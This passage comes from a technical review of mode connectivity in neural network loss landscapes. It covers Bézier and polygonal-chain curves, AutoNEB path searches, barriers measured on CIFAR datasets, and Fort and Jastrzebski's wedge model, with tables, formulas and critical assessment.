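| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
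| Small convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 12.3–12.4% | 13.7% | 13.3% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.045 | 6.9–7.0% | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| ResNet-158 | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.047 | 5.6–5.7% | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.033–0.035 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 4.5–4.6% | 4.8% | 10.4% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 0.141 | 0.2 | 29.4–29.9% | 31.2% | 30.9% |
| ResNet-164 | CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 0.098 | 0.109 | 24.4% | 26.1% | 26.1% |

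For ResNet-164, the straight line between the same endpoints reaches a loss of 5.53 and a test error of 98.8%. Loss rises by between 0.02 and 0.03 along the curves, compared with about 5.45 along the line, and the worst test error on the curves is less than two percentage points above the error at the endpoints.

The loss on the ResNet-158 chain triples but remains small in absolute terms. On the Wide ResNet chain, the test error averages 6.9% and peaks at 10.4%, more than double the error at the ends. Yet the training loss hardly rises, and every sampled network on the chain labels the training images perfectly. The search minimises only training loss, so it can find a path through networks that generalise worse. The Bézier curve between the same two networks avoids most of the increase in test error, so the increase on the chain is not inherent to connecting them.

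The recurrent language model has a milder version of the same problem. Training perplexity is 37.5 and 39.2 at the ends of the Bézier curve and falls as low as 29.8 along it. Test perplexity rises from 79 to 84 on the curve, far below the 616 on the straight line.

On the ResNet-164 chain, the loss is low at the two ends and at the bend, and it rises slightly toward the middle of each straight piece. The bend is a third good network, with almost no barrier on the straight line between it and either end. The three networks do not form a basin, however, because there is a very high barrier on the straight line between the two ends.

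Testing one pair of networks per architecture doesn't show how much the results vary. Anokhin and Yarotsky repeated the search on several pairs, using the original code. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the worst test accuracy on the chain averaged 91.25%, with a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 91.67% at the ends. Smaller networks lost more accuracy. Between the ends and the worst point, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 61.4% for a fully connected network with three layers, and from 82.6% to 81.0% for a small convolutional network.

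Anokhin and Yarotsky also tried chains with three bends, and in all their comparisons these had slightly lower worst test accuracy than chains with one. For networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, it was 57.9% with three bends and 58.7% with one. A chain with three bends can copy any chain with one by placing the extra bends on its straight pieces, so geometry cannot explain the lower accuracy. The cause is probably the search, because each draw of $t$ falls on one straight piece and updates only the bends at its ends, so every bend gets less training in the same number of epochs.

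Researchers still vary the shape. *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) uses a cubic Bézier curve, which has two adjustable points:

$$\phi_\theta(t) = (1-t)^3 w_1 + 3t(1-t)^2\,\theta_1 + 3t^2(1-t)\,\theta_2 + t^3 w_2$$

If a curve has only one adjustable point, moving that point changes both the early and late parts. The cubic curve allows separate control near each end, which may matter when the landscape around the two networks differs.

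### How long the curves are, and how many there are

The Bézier curves were between 1.30 and 2.13 times as long as the straight line, and the chains were between 1.64 and 3.48 times as long. For comparison, a semicircle over the same line would be 1.57 times as long. The chain was longer than the Bézier curve in every case. ResNet-158 had the longest curve of each kind, at 2.13 and 3.48 times. The residual networks had lower error on their straight lines than VGG-16 did on the same dataset, but their curves were not shorter.

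Many such curves can connect the same two networks. Garipov and colleagues used different random seeds to train two chains between the same pair of VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10. The networks were 50 apart in weight space. The bends of the two chains both started at the midpoint between the networks but ended up 29.6 apart.

The distances also suggest that the two searches moved their bends in related directions. If each chain was 1.83 times as long as the straight line, like the VGG-16 chain in the main experiments, and had legs of equal length, each bend ended up about 38 from the midpoint. Unrelated directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so bends that had moved that far in unrelated directions would be about 54 apart. The bends were only 29.6 apart, which would put their directions about 45 degrees apart.

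Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later found volumes of connecting curves, with at least 10 dimensions for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Ivan Skorokhodov and Mikhail Burtsev searched for planes on which the loss surface resembles a chosen picture and succeeded with every picture they used. Izmailov, Garipov and Wilson, in *Visualizing Mode Connectivity*, take this result as a hint that the large number of dimensions itself provides many routes to good solutions. If so, finding a low-loss curve between two networks is weak evidence of any special relationship between them.

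### Larger layers

Garipov and colleagues tested whether extra weights make networks easier to connect. They took a network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers and gave each fully connected layer 300, 500, 800 or 1,000 neurons. At each size, they trained two networks and connected them with a Bézier curve. With larger layers, the highest loss on the curve came closer to the loss at its ends, and the curve became shorter relative to the straight line between the two networks. They suggest that more weights allow more flexibility in choosing a route.

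The experiment covers only about a threefold range of sizes, with one pair of networks at each size. Anokhin and Yarotsky's reruns support the result over a wider range, for networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10. With 100 hidden neurons, the lowest test accuracy on the chain was 2.5 percentage points below the accuracy at its ends. The gap was 1.0 points with 500 neurons, 0.2 with 1,000 and 0.4 with 2,000. The accuracies have standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 points, so the difference between the last two gaps is too small to rank them.

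### The trivial path through the origin

Constant accuracy along a path can be a trivial result. For ReLU networks without batch normalisation, Garipov and colleagues describe a path between any two networks along which accuracy is at least as high as the worse network's, except at a single point.

The first half of the path shrinks the first network to zero by multiplying the weights of every layer by a number $s$ that falls from 1 to 0, and the biases of layer $i$ by $s^i$. This multiplies the final outputs of a network with $n$ layers by $s^n$, so every predicted label stays the same until $s$ reaches 0. The second half grows the second network from zero in the same way, with $s$ rising from 0 to 1.

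The loss does not stay low on this path. In a network with 16 layers, reducing $s$ from 1 to 0.9 shrinks the final outputs to less than a fifth of their size, which moves the predicted probabilities toward equality. Near the origin they are almost equal, and the cross-entropy approaches $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ for ten classes or $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ for a hundred. The trivial path therefore connects the two networks only when the test is accuracy, while the curves in the table also keep the loss low.

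But a low loss does not rule out rescaling between layers that leaves the network's function unchanged. Garipov and colleagues therefore also checked whether predictions change along the curve. They averaged the predictions of the network at one end of a ResNet-164 chain with those of a network farther along it. The test error of the averaged predictions began to fall about a tenth of the way along, and from $t = 0.4$ it was as low as when the two ends were averaged. A rescaled copy of the first network would make the same predictions as the original, so averaging the two would not reduce the error.

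Izmailov and colleagues add a simpler argument. The networks at the two ends make different predictions, so the predictions must change somewhere on any path between them. On the path through the origin, all the predicted labels that differ between the two networks change at a single point, while on the trained curve useful differences appear early.

### Networks trained in different ways

The two ends in these experiments differed only in their random seeds. Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, tested whether the method also connects networks with different training settings. Their reference network was a VGG-16 that they trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with SGD and batches of 100 images. They then trained six others, each with one change:

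- batches of 4,000 images
- Adam instead of SGD
- a learning rate that fell steadily instead of in steps
- weight decay 100 times weaker
- larger random starting weights
- no data augmentation (the reference run used randomly cropped images)

Some of these changes seemed likely to produce isolated networks, because earlier work had found that large batches lead to sharper minima than small ones and that Adam reaches very different solutions from SGD. Gotmare and colleagues nevertheless connected the reference network to all six others with one-bend chains. After a few epochs of curve training, the networks on each chain had almost the same validation accuracy (accuracy on images not used for training) as the ends. Joining two of these chains at the reference network connects any two of the other six, though with more bends. The experiment covers one architecture and one dataset, and changes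 one setting at a time.

Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics* that the method still minimises the average loss along the curve when the networks at the two ends have unequal loss.

Gotmare and colleagues also used the curves to study SGD with restarts, which repeatedly lowers the learning rate and then resets it to a high value. Other researchers had proposed that each reset lets the network escape one local minimum and settle in another. Gotmare and colleagues saved the weights just before the resets at epochs 30, 70 and 150. The straight lines from the epoch 30 and epoch 70 weights to the epoch 150 weights both crossed a barrier in training loss. Comparable lines in a run without restarts had no barrier. But in the plane through the weights from epochs 70 and 150 and the bend of the curve between them, the two networks did not appear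 to lie in separate basins, and neither was at a minimum. Gotmare and colleagues concluded that the proposed explanation might be an oversimplification.

The plane is weak evidence for that conclusion because the search placed the bend to connect the two networks. A plane chosen this way also makes separately trained networks look connected. If two networks share a basin only when the straight line between them has no barrier, the networks from epochs 70 and 150 are in different basins.

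Training loss and validation loss follow different patterns in the same plane. The region between the two networks had higher training loss than either of them but lower validation loss. The networks on the curve had lower training loss than the network from epoch 150 but generalised less well than either endpoint.

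## How did Draxler and colleagues search for the lowest path?

Garipov and colleagues trained a curve to have a low average loss. Draxler and colleagues set a different target, the path whose highest loss is as low as possible. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights of two trained networks and $p$ is a path from one to the other, the target is

$$p^* = \arg\min_{p}\ \max_{\theta \in p} L(\theta)$$

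A path leaves the low-loss region if even one point on it is above the threshold. A path with a low average loss can still have a short spike, so minimizing the maximum loss is a better way to test whether two modes are connected.

### A problem from chemistry

The potential energy of a group of atoms depends on their positions, and stable arrangements are minima of this energy. In *Nudged elastic band method for finding minimum energy paths of transitions*, Jónsson, Mills and Jacobsen (1998) describe the search for the lowest-energy route from one stable arrangement to another, called the minimum energy path. The highest point on this route is a saddle point, like a mountain pass at the low point of a ridge. Its height gives the activation energy, which chemists need to estimate how fast a reaction happens.

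Draxler and colleagues replaced atomic positions with network weights and energy with the training loss. The highest loss on an optimised path is its saddle loss. They credit Ballard and colleagues with first using the chemists' method on neural networks, in 2016, on networks with one hidden layer. With three hidden neurons, high barriers separated the minima, and with more neurons the barriers disappeared. A follow-up on MNIST also found no significant barriers, but its network mislabelled 14.8% of the images, while even a linear classifier gets only 12% wrong. That left open whether there are barriers in networks that perform well.

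### Springs that cut corners

The method represents a path as a chain of pivots $p_0, \dots, p_{N+1}$. Each pivot is a complete network, and the two trained networks stay fixed at the ends. If the pivots followed only the loss, they would run downhill and leave the pass empty. The simplest remedy is to join neighbouring pivots with springs of stiffness $k$ and minimise

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(p_i) + \frac{k}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{N} \lVert p_{i+1}-p_i\rVert^2$$

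Jónsson and colleagues tried this on a model of an atom that can bond with either of two others. At a stiffness of 1.0, the springs pulled the chain tight across the inside of a bend in the valley, so it crossed higher ground than necessary. At 0.1, the chain kept closer to the valley floor, but the pivots slid down from the pass towards the two minima. This left few near the top, the part of the path the search is supposed to measure.

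Corner-cutting happens even in the two-weight model $y = pqx$ with a single pivot between the solutions (2, ½) and (½, 2). The zero-loss curve passes through (1, 1), but with $k = 1$ the springs pull the pivot towards the midpoint of the straight line, and it settles at about (1.08, 1.08), where the loss is 0.026.

Each fault comes from one component of one force. The springs pull the chain off the valley floor with the part of their force that points sideways, and the loss drags pivots off the pass with the part that points along the chain. The nudged elastic band deletes both parts. The force on pivot $i$ becomes

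$$F_i = -\big(g_i - \langle g_i, \hat\tau_i\rangle\,\hat\tau_i\big) + \langle s_i, \hat\tau_i\rangle\,\hat\tau_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss at the pivot, $s_i$ is the spring force on it, and $\hat\tau_i$ is a vector of length 1 along the chain. The loss can now move a pivot only across the path, and the springs can move it only along the path, which keeps the spacing even. In the two-weight example, take the direction of the chain to be that of the line between the pivot's two neighbours. The springs pull at right angles to this line, so their force drops out and the loss takes the pivot all the way to (1, 1).

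Henkelman and Jónsson (2000), in *Improved tangent estimate in the nudged elastic band method*, found that estimating the direction $\hat\tau_i$ from both neighbouring pivots can produce kinks in the path. The kinks form where the energy changes steeply along the path, the force that pushes pivots back onto the path is weak, and the pivots are close together. In one test, a chain of 11 pivots converged smoothly, while a chain of 25 developed very large kinks. They instead pointed $\hat\tau_i$ along the line to whichever neighbour has the higher energy, and Draxler and colleagues adopted this method.

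The networks in the 2018 experiments had no springs between them, however. Draxler and colleagues could not find a stiffness that worked for different loss surfaces and different numbers of pivots, so they set the spring force to zero and moved the pivots back to equal spacing at every step. Chemists call this variant the string method. Sheppard, Terrell and Henkelman (2008), in *Optimization methods for finding minimum energy paths*, compared the two and called them "essentially equivalent". (Draxler and colleagues write at this point that the loss force acts parallel to the path. That contradicts their own formula and must be a slip.)

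### Adding pivots where they are needed

A chain can have low loss at every pivot and still pass through higher loss between them, as the two-weight chain through (1, 1) does on a small scale. Adding pivots would let the chain follow the valley more closely, but each one requires more computation.

AutoNEB, short for automated nudged elastic band, starts with a few pivots and adds more only where needed. Kolsbjerg, Groves and Hammer published it for chemistry in 2016. In the version for neural networks, each cycle optimises the chain for a fixed number of steps, then measures the loss at nine points between every pair of neighbouring pivots. It compares each measured loss with a straight-line estimate between the losses at the two pivots. If a loss exceeds its estimate by more than 20% of the range of losses along the chain, AutoNEB inserts a new pivot where the excess is largest. For example,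 if two neighbours have losses of 0.02 and 0.04, the estimate halfway between them is 0.03. A measured loss of 0.05 exceeds this by 0.02. If the losses at the pivots range from 0.01 to 0.06, the excess is 40% of the range, so AutoNEB adds a pivot.

For ResNets, Draxler and colleagues ran 14 cycles with a total of 16,000 steps, lowering the learning rate twice. On a typical path for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the first four cycles cut the highest loss by a factor of five, and the first cycle at a lower learning rate then halved it. Each step for this network used 512 images per pivot, so a pivot present from the start was trained for about 164 epochs, compared with 136 for either end network. A path with several pivots therefore takes several times as much computation as one network, although different processors can update the pivots at the same time.

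The chemists' AutoNEB can also end with a step that improves the estimate of the saddle. ASE's *Nudged elastic band*, the documentation of a software package for atomic simulations, describes how one "climbing" pivot, free of the spring forces, moves uphill along the chain until it reaches the saddle. Draxler and colleagues' algorithm lacks this step and uses the highest loss measured on the final path as the saddle loss.

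### Replacing bad paths with detours

The search starts from the straight line and improves the path locally, so it can settle in one valley when a lower one exists elsewhere. The saddle loss it finds is therefore an upper bound, and the best possible path between the two networks may peak at a much lower loss. The bound could fail if the loss had a narrow spike between the measured points, so Draxler and colleagues sampled their paths densely.

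Paths between other networks can tighten the bound. Let $L_{AB}$ be the saddle loss on a path from network A to network B, and $L_{BC}$ the saddle loss on a path from B to C. Following one path and then the other leads from A to C, and the highest loss on the combined route is the higher of the two. The lowest possible saddle loss between A and C, marked with an asterisk, therefore satisfies

$$L^*_{AC} \le \max(L_{AB},\ L_{BC})$$

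Suppose the search finds $L_{AB} = 0.03$ and $L_{BC} = 0.05$, while a direct search from A to C finds only a path with a saddle loss of 0.09. The direct path is redundant because the detour through B has a saddle loss of 0.05. A detour's saddle loss is that of its worst part, whereas ordinary distances would add up, here to 0.08. A detour through many networks therefore still has a low saddle loss as long as every part of it does.

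Ten networks form 45 pairs, but nine paths are enough to link them all if the paths form a tree, a network of links without loops. The procedure for ResNets worked like this:

1. Connect the first network to each of the other nine with AutoNEB.
2. Remove the path with the highest saddle loss, which splits the tree into two groups.
3. Pick one network from each group, choosing a pair that has not yet had a search, and run AutoNEB between them.
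4. Keep the new path if its saddle loss is lower. Otherwise put the old one back.
5. Repeat from step 2. If every pair across the split has already had a search, keep the old path permanently and move on to the next highest.

If the process runs to the end, it produces the minimum spanning tree, the nine links that connect all the networks with the lowest total saddle loss. The highest saddle loss on the tree's route between any two networks is the best available bound for that pair. Because each AutoNEB run takes a lot of computation, Draxler and colleagues stopped once the saddle losses in the tree were all similar. For DenseNets, whose gradients take more computation, they trained only four networks and connected the best one to the other three.

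### What the paths look like

The paper's appendix covers 14 architectures on two datasets. The table below lists nine of them, with the value at the minima first and the value at the saddle second. In the names of the plain convolutional networks (CNNs), the first number is the layer width, and "x3" means three layers.

| Network | CIFAR-10 training loss | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-100 training loss | CIFAR-100 test error |
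|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-12 | 0.5428 → 0.6381 | 21.4% → 23.6% | 1.6167 → 1.9029 | 51.0% → 54.2% |
| CNN-96 | 0.3324 → 0.3900 | 17.9% → 19.3% | 1.0549 → 1.3304 | 45.6% → 48.4% |
| CNN-48x3 | 0.0918 → 0.1164 | 13.4% → 15.2% | 0.4393 → 0.6124 | 43.7% → 45.5% |
| ResNet-8 | 0.2045 → 0.2086 | 12.0% → 12.5% | 1.0894 → 1.1547 | 39.6% → 40.6% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.0162 → 0.0324 | 8.5% → 8.9% | 0.3528 → 0.5442 | 33.3% → 34.7% |
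| ResNet-44 | 0.0031 → 0.0060 | 7.1% → 7.4% | 0.0753 → 0.2117 | 30.8% → 32.5% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.0022 → 0.0141 | 6.9% → 7.4% | 0.0428 → 0.2978 | 30.3% → 32.4% |
| DenseNet-40-12 | 0.0008 → 0.0046 | 5.6% → 6.0% | 0.0101 → 0.0808 | 26.3% → 27.7% |
| DenseNet-100-12-BC | 0.0005 → 0.0026 | 4.9% → 5.1% | 0.0050 → 0.0223 | 23.7% → 24.6% |

Each saddle value is the highest value of its measure along a path, averaged over paths, so the highest test error and the highest training loss may occur at different points on a path.

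Harder data has the clearest effect. In all 14 architectures, the training loss rises more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-20, it rises by 0.19 on CIFAR-100, about twelve times the rise of 0.016 on CIFAR-10.

Draxler and colleagues write that the gap between a CNN's saddle loss and the loss at its minima shrinks as the network gets wider and especially as it gets deeper. On CIFAR-10, widening a CNN from 12 to 96 channels reduces the gap from 0.095 to 0.058. On CIFAR-100, the same change hardly affects it (0.286 and 0.276). Adding a second layer to CNN-48 reduces the gap from 0.058 to 0.016 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.30 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100, but a third layer brings little or no further improvement.

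In ResNets, the saddle loss falls with depth, from 0.2086 with 8 layers to 0.0060 with 44 on CIFAR-10. Most of that decrease comes from lower loss at the minima. The rise from minimum to saddle shows no clear trend with depth, and on CIFAR-100 it is smallest for the shallowest ResNet. ResNet-56 is an exception, with a higher saddle loss than ResNet-44 on both datasets. Because every saddle loss is an upper bound, ResNet-56 may have higher barriers, or the search may have done worse on it.

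Two tables of results give direct evidence that the quality of the search matters this much. The table in the main text submitted for review in February 2018 is smaller than the one in the appendix. It has the same losses at the minima but mostly higher losses at the saddles. For DenseNet-40-12 on CIFAR-10, the saddle loss is 0.019 in the main text and 0.0046 in the appendix. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, it is 0.674 in the main text and 0.5442 in the appendix. The minima had not changed, so the difference must come from the paths.

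The same two sets of results probably explain why the reported increases in test error differ within the paper. For DenseNets, the main text gives the largest increase as 1 percentage point on CIFAR-10 and 2 on CIFAR-100, while the appendix text gives 0.4 and 1.5, and the appendix table gives 0.3 and 1.4. For ResNets on CIFAR-100, the main text gives 3 points and the appendix text gives 2.9, but the appendix table shows no increase above 2.2 for any ResNet.

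### Is this "essentially no barriers"?

Whether the rise in loss is small, as the paper's title implies, depends on what one compares it with. For DenseNet-40-12 on CIFAR-100, the training loss at the saddle is eight times the training loss at the minima, but only a sixteenth of the test loss at the minima (1.30) and less than a fiftieth of the loss of an untrained network (4.6). From the minima to the saddle, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gives to the correct labels of training images, which follows directly from the cross-entropy, falls from 99% to 92%. The test loss rises from 1.30 to 1.31.

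Draxler and colleagues reasonably reject the ratio of the loss at the saddle to the loss at the minimum as a measure, because a network that fits its training data perfectly has a loss close to zero, so even a small rise gives a large ratio. They prefer to compare the saddle with the loss of an untrained network and with the test loss, but both comparisons can make a barrier look too small. An untrained network's loss is so high that almost any path between trained networks looks flat beside it, and the test loss is far above the training loss when networks fit the training images much better than new ones.

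Their summary is also too favourable for some networks. They say the saddle losses of the deeper ResNets are about two orders of magnitude below the loss of an untrained network. That is roughly right on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the saddle losses of ResNet-20 to ResNet-56 are only 8 to 22 times lower. They also say that the saddle losses on CIFAR-100 are less than a third of the test loss, but ResNet-20's is 38% of its test loss.

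The appendix gives a more informative measure, the epoch at which the loss during ordinary training first falls below the saddle loss. For ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, that happens only in the last of 136 epochs, so the worst network on the path fits the data almost as well as a finished one. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, it happens at epoch 71, so the worst network on that path fits the training images about as well as one halfway through training. "Essentially no barriers" is a fair description of the ResNets and DenseNets on CIFAR-10 and of the DenseNets on CIFAR-100. For the ResNets on CIFAR-100, "low barriers" would be more accurate, at least for the paths the search found.

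Later runs of AutoNEB sometimes found no rise in loss along the path. Di Carlo and colleagues used AutoNEB to connect Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, and the loss along the path was often lower than at the ends. They suggest that the pull between neighbouring pivots reduces the noise in training, so the pivots reach lower loss than the end networks. In that case the end networks were not quite at the bottom of the valley, although the valley's sides are steeper in the middle of the path.

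A similar argument about what to compare the barrier with has arisen in quantum physics. Dai and Soljačić (2026), in *Essentially No Energy Barrier Between Independent Fermionic Neural Quantum State Minima*, adapted AutoNEB to networks that represent the quantum state of six electrons, where the energy of the state serves as the loss. They tested only one pair of independently trained networks, and the energy rose by 0.00072 hartree (the atomic unit of energy) along the path between them. This is tiny compared with the total energy of 40.8 hartree and the rise of 1.86 hartree on the straight line, but it is about four times the statistical uncertainty in the energy of either network. The variance of the angular momentum, which should be zero in a perfect solution, rose about 65-fold along the path. Dai and Soljačić argue, much as Draxler and colleagues did, that this factor is large because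 the two trained networks are such good solutions.

### From ten networks to one region

Draxler and colleagues concluded that minima "essentially form a connected manifold", meaning that all points with a loss below some low threshold belong to a single connected piece. They supported this with two informal arguments about spare capacity in wide networks. They also inferred that the loss has at least one flat direction at each minimum besides those due to rescaling, because a flat path must leave the minimum in some direction.

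A tree of nine paths shows that ten networks lie in one connected piece of the low-loss region, if the loss threshold is at least as high as the highest saddle in the tree. The published saddle values are averages over the tree, so the threshold has to be somewhat higher than those. The tree does not show that every low-loss point belongs to that piece. Suppose a fraction $f$ of training runs ended in some other piece. The probability that none of ten runs ended there would be $(1-f)^{10}$, which is 35% for $f = 0.1$ and 5% for $f = 0.26$. Ten connected networks are thus compatible with up to about a quarter of all runs ending elsewhere, and four connected DenseNets with up to about half.

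The result is much stronger evidence against the older picture of isolated optima. If training ended at random in one of a vast number of separate wells, two runs would almost never end in the same one, let alone ten. A handful of networks is therefore enough to reject that picture for the architectures tested, at the loss levels in the table.

A loss surface with low barriers can still have many distinct minima. Verpoort and Lee, in *Archetypal landscapes for deep neural networks*, studied loss surfaces using the concepts of minima and transition states from chemistry. For deep networks with little data, they describe many minima of similar loss with low barriers between them. Such a surface counts as one connected region if the threshold is above those barriers and as many separate regions if it is below them.

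The 2018 experiments used only networks trained with standard SGD, and other training methods may reach less accessible parts of the landscape. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, compared SGD with a quasi-Newton method, which uses estimates of the curvature to choose its steps. They trained four kinds of small network on MNIST and kept 48 solutions in each set. For 300 random pairs per set, they optimised a path made of a straight line plus ten sine waves and recorded its highest loss. This loss was lower between SGD solutions than between quasi-Newton solutions for every kind of network except an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. Their search minimised the total loss along the path rather than the maximum, with a penalty on long steps, so these values too are upper bounds on the lowest achievable maximum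 loss. Part of the difference may come from how well the search works on each kind of solution.

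## What shape does the low-loss region have as a whole?

A low-loss path between two networks shows that they belong to the same region, but not whether that region is a thin winding tube or something much larger. Fort and Jastrzebski proposed a model in which the low-loss region is a union of very high-dimensional flat pieces, which they call wedges, that cross one another.

They designed the model to fit earlier findings, including the barriers on straight lines between trained networks and the low-loss curves that avoid those barriers. From the steady fall in loss that Goodfellow and colleagues had seen between starting and trained weights, they inferred that the region extends a long way in some directions. They also used a 2018 experiment by Chunyuan Li and others, who confined training to a random slice of weight space. Networks trained this way performed about as well as usual once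 the slice had enough dimensions. The number of dimensions needed, called the intrinsic dimension, was far below the number of weights, so low-loss points must be widespread enough for a random slice of that size to contain some.

### Wedges and the toy loss

In a weight space with $D$ dimensions, a wedge extends without limit along $n$ long directions and has only a tiny width along the other $D-n$, its short directions. In the model, $n is just below $D$, so nearly all directions are long. In the simplest version, every wedge lines up with the axes, and there is one wedge for each choice of $n$ axes. Fort and Jastrzebski checked that their conclusions did not depend on this alignment.

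The toy loss of a point $P$ is its distance from the nearest wedge, with the tiny width ignored. To compute it, sort the coordinates by absolute value, keep the $D-n$ smallest, and take the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$L_{\text{toy}}(P) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{D-n} P_{(i)}^2}, \qquad |P_{(1)}| \le |P_{(2)}| \le \dots \le |P_{(D)}|$$

With $D = 4$ and $n = 2$, there are six wedges, each the plane containing two of the four axes. For the point (5, 0.3, −2, 0.4), the two smallest coordinates in absolute value are 0.3 and 0.4, so the loss is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$. The nearest wedge is the plane of the first and third axes, and the nearest point on it is (5, 0, −2, 0).

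The points $A = (2, 2, 0, 0)$ and $B = (0, 2, 2, 0)$ have zero loss and lie on different wedges. The straight line between them consists of the points $(2-2a,\ 2,\ 2a,\ 0)$. Its loss is the smaller of $2-2a$ and $2a$, which rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0. But the two wedges share the second axis, so a path that runs straight from $A$ to $(0, 2, 0, 0)$ and then straight to $B$ stays on the wedges and has zero loss throughout.

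In a realistic number of dimensions, the region where two wedges intersect is still long in almost every direction. A point there has to be close to zero in the short directions of both wedges. If each wedge has 300 short directions chosen at random out of a million, the two sets share only 0.09 directions on average. The intersection therefore has about 600 short directions and about 999,400 long ones.

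The toy loss also reproduces the result about random slices. A point must satisfy $D-n$ conditions to lie on a wedge, and a $d$-dimensional slice has $d$ numbers that can be adjusted to satisfy them. In ordinary space, for example, a random line almost always hits a given plane but almost never hits a given line. When Fort and Jastrzebski minimised the toy loss within random slices, they succeeded once $d$ exceeded $D-n$. If real landscapes are like this, the intrinsic dimension of a task is the number of short directions.

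### A simpler search for paths

To look for the same structure in real networks, Fort and Jastrzebski used a simpler search than the ones from 2018:

1. Divide the straight line between two trained networks into segments.
2. At each division, set up the hyperplane perpendicular to the line, which has $D-1$ dimensions.
3. Start where the line meets the hyperplane and minimise the training loss without leaving the hyperplane.
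4. Join the resulting points with straight pieces.

Draxler and colleagues had to keep moving their pivots back to equal spacing. This method confines each point to its own hyperplane, so it cannot slide toward either end of the path.

Fort and Jastrzebski trained their main test network on CIFAR-10 with Adam. It had three convolutional layers with 16, 32 and 32 filters, which together hold about 14,000 weights. They report repeating the experiments on other small networks and on four image datasets, but do not plot those results.

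They compared the directions in which the low-loss path departs from the straight line. Within each half of the path, the departures pointed in roughly the same direction, while departures from different halves were nearly perpendicular. Wedges can explain this. Near the first network, the search has to remove what the second network contributes in the short directions of the first wedge, and near the second network, it has to remove what the first contributes in the short directions of the second wedge. These two sets of directions hardly overlap.

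However, paths in the model need not show this pattern. On the four-dimensional path through (0, 2, 0, 0), every departure from the straight line points in the direction (−1, 0, −1, 0), in both halves. On any path with a single bend, including the chains of Garipov and colleagues, the departures also share one direction, from the midpoint of the line toward the bend. The two perpendicular groups therefore result partly from how this search works.

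The predicted labels also changed steadily over the first half of the path and then stayed constant over the second. Fort and Jastrzebski took this as a sign that each wedge corresponds to a particular function or family of functions. But if each wedge held a single function, the labels would have stayed constant over the first half too.

Counting short directions is closer to a real test of the model, which predicts more of them where wedges cross. A convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST had about 300 at each end of the path and more in the middle. The count at the ends is close to the intrinsic dimension that Chunyuan Li and others had measured for such a network on this dataset. Di Carlo and colleagues later found greater curvature in the interior of low-loss paths in larger networks, which also fits this prediction.

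### Surfaces through many networks

If many wedges cross, a single low-loss surface should be able to join more than two networks. Fort and Jastrzebski call an $m$-dimensional surface that joins $m+1$ networks an $m$-connector, so an ordinary path is a 1-connector. To build larger ones, they chose points among the weighted averages of all $m+1$ networks, took a $(D-m)$-dimensional hyperplane through each point, and minimised the loss within it as before. They found connectors up to $m = 10$, which by their definition joins 11 networks. The number of short directions in the middle grew with $m$, as expected if the middle lies where $m+1$ wedges cross.

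Low-loss paths between all pairs of networks would not guarantee such a surface. On a ring, for example, a path joins any two points, but no surface within the ring spans three of them. The discovery of $m$-connectors therefore adds to what mode connectivity had already shown.

Still, it is unsurprising that the search found a low-loss point in each hyperplane. Training succeeds even in random slices with far fewer dimensions than weight space, and these hyperplanes have at most ten fewer. A harder requirement is that the loss also stays low everywhere between the optimised points. Nobody can check this densely in ten dimensions, because a grid with ten points along each direction has ten billion points.

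### Tunnel width and averaged weights

In random directions, a wedge looks like a round tunnel. Fort and Jastrzebski measured the tunnel's angular width, which is how far a network can move from an optimum before the loss becomes high. On CIFAR-10, higher learning rates gave wider tunnels and larger batches gave narrower ones. Stronger weight decay also widened the tunnels, as did dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Both effects disappeared when the weight decay or dropout was too strong.

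These measurements describe how training settings affect where a network ends up, but they hardly test the model. A wider tunnel in random directions means only that the average curvature is lower relative to the size of the weights. Fort and Jastrzebski acknowledge that the results do not directly confirm their model.

They also predicted when stochastic weight averaging would produce a network with high loss. This method raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles, saves a snapshot of the weights at the end of each cycle, and averages the snapshots into one network. If a high learning rate moves the network from one wedge to another between snapshots, the average should have high loss. In the four-dimensional example, the average of $A$ and $B$ is (1, 2, 1, 0), whose loss is 1. The average of two points on the same wedge, such as (2, 2, 0, 0) and (4, 1, 0, 0), has zero loss.

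A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 behaved as predicted. The averaged network performed well when the maximum learning rate was low, but worse than a single snapshot when it was high. Averaging the snapshots' predictions avoids the problem because it doesn't use any network between the snapshots.

The prediction was correct but not specific to wedges. It would hold in any landscape with barriers between distant snapshots, and Gotmare and colleagues had already measured such barriers.

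### What the model assumes

The two best-known facts about mode connectivity, high loss on the straight line and low loss on a curved path, are built into the model. It cannot count them as successes. One of the anonymous NeurIPS reviewers of Fort and Jastrzebski's paper raised this problem, warning that such a model risks overfitting to phenomena that are already known. Another could not follow how the wedges were constructed, and asked why the paper's illustration showed disks when the text described boxes. (In three dimensions, a wedge with two long directions is a thin flat plate, and the disks are such plates cut off at a finite size.)

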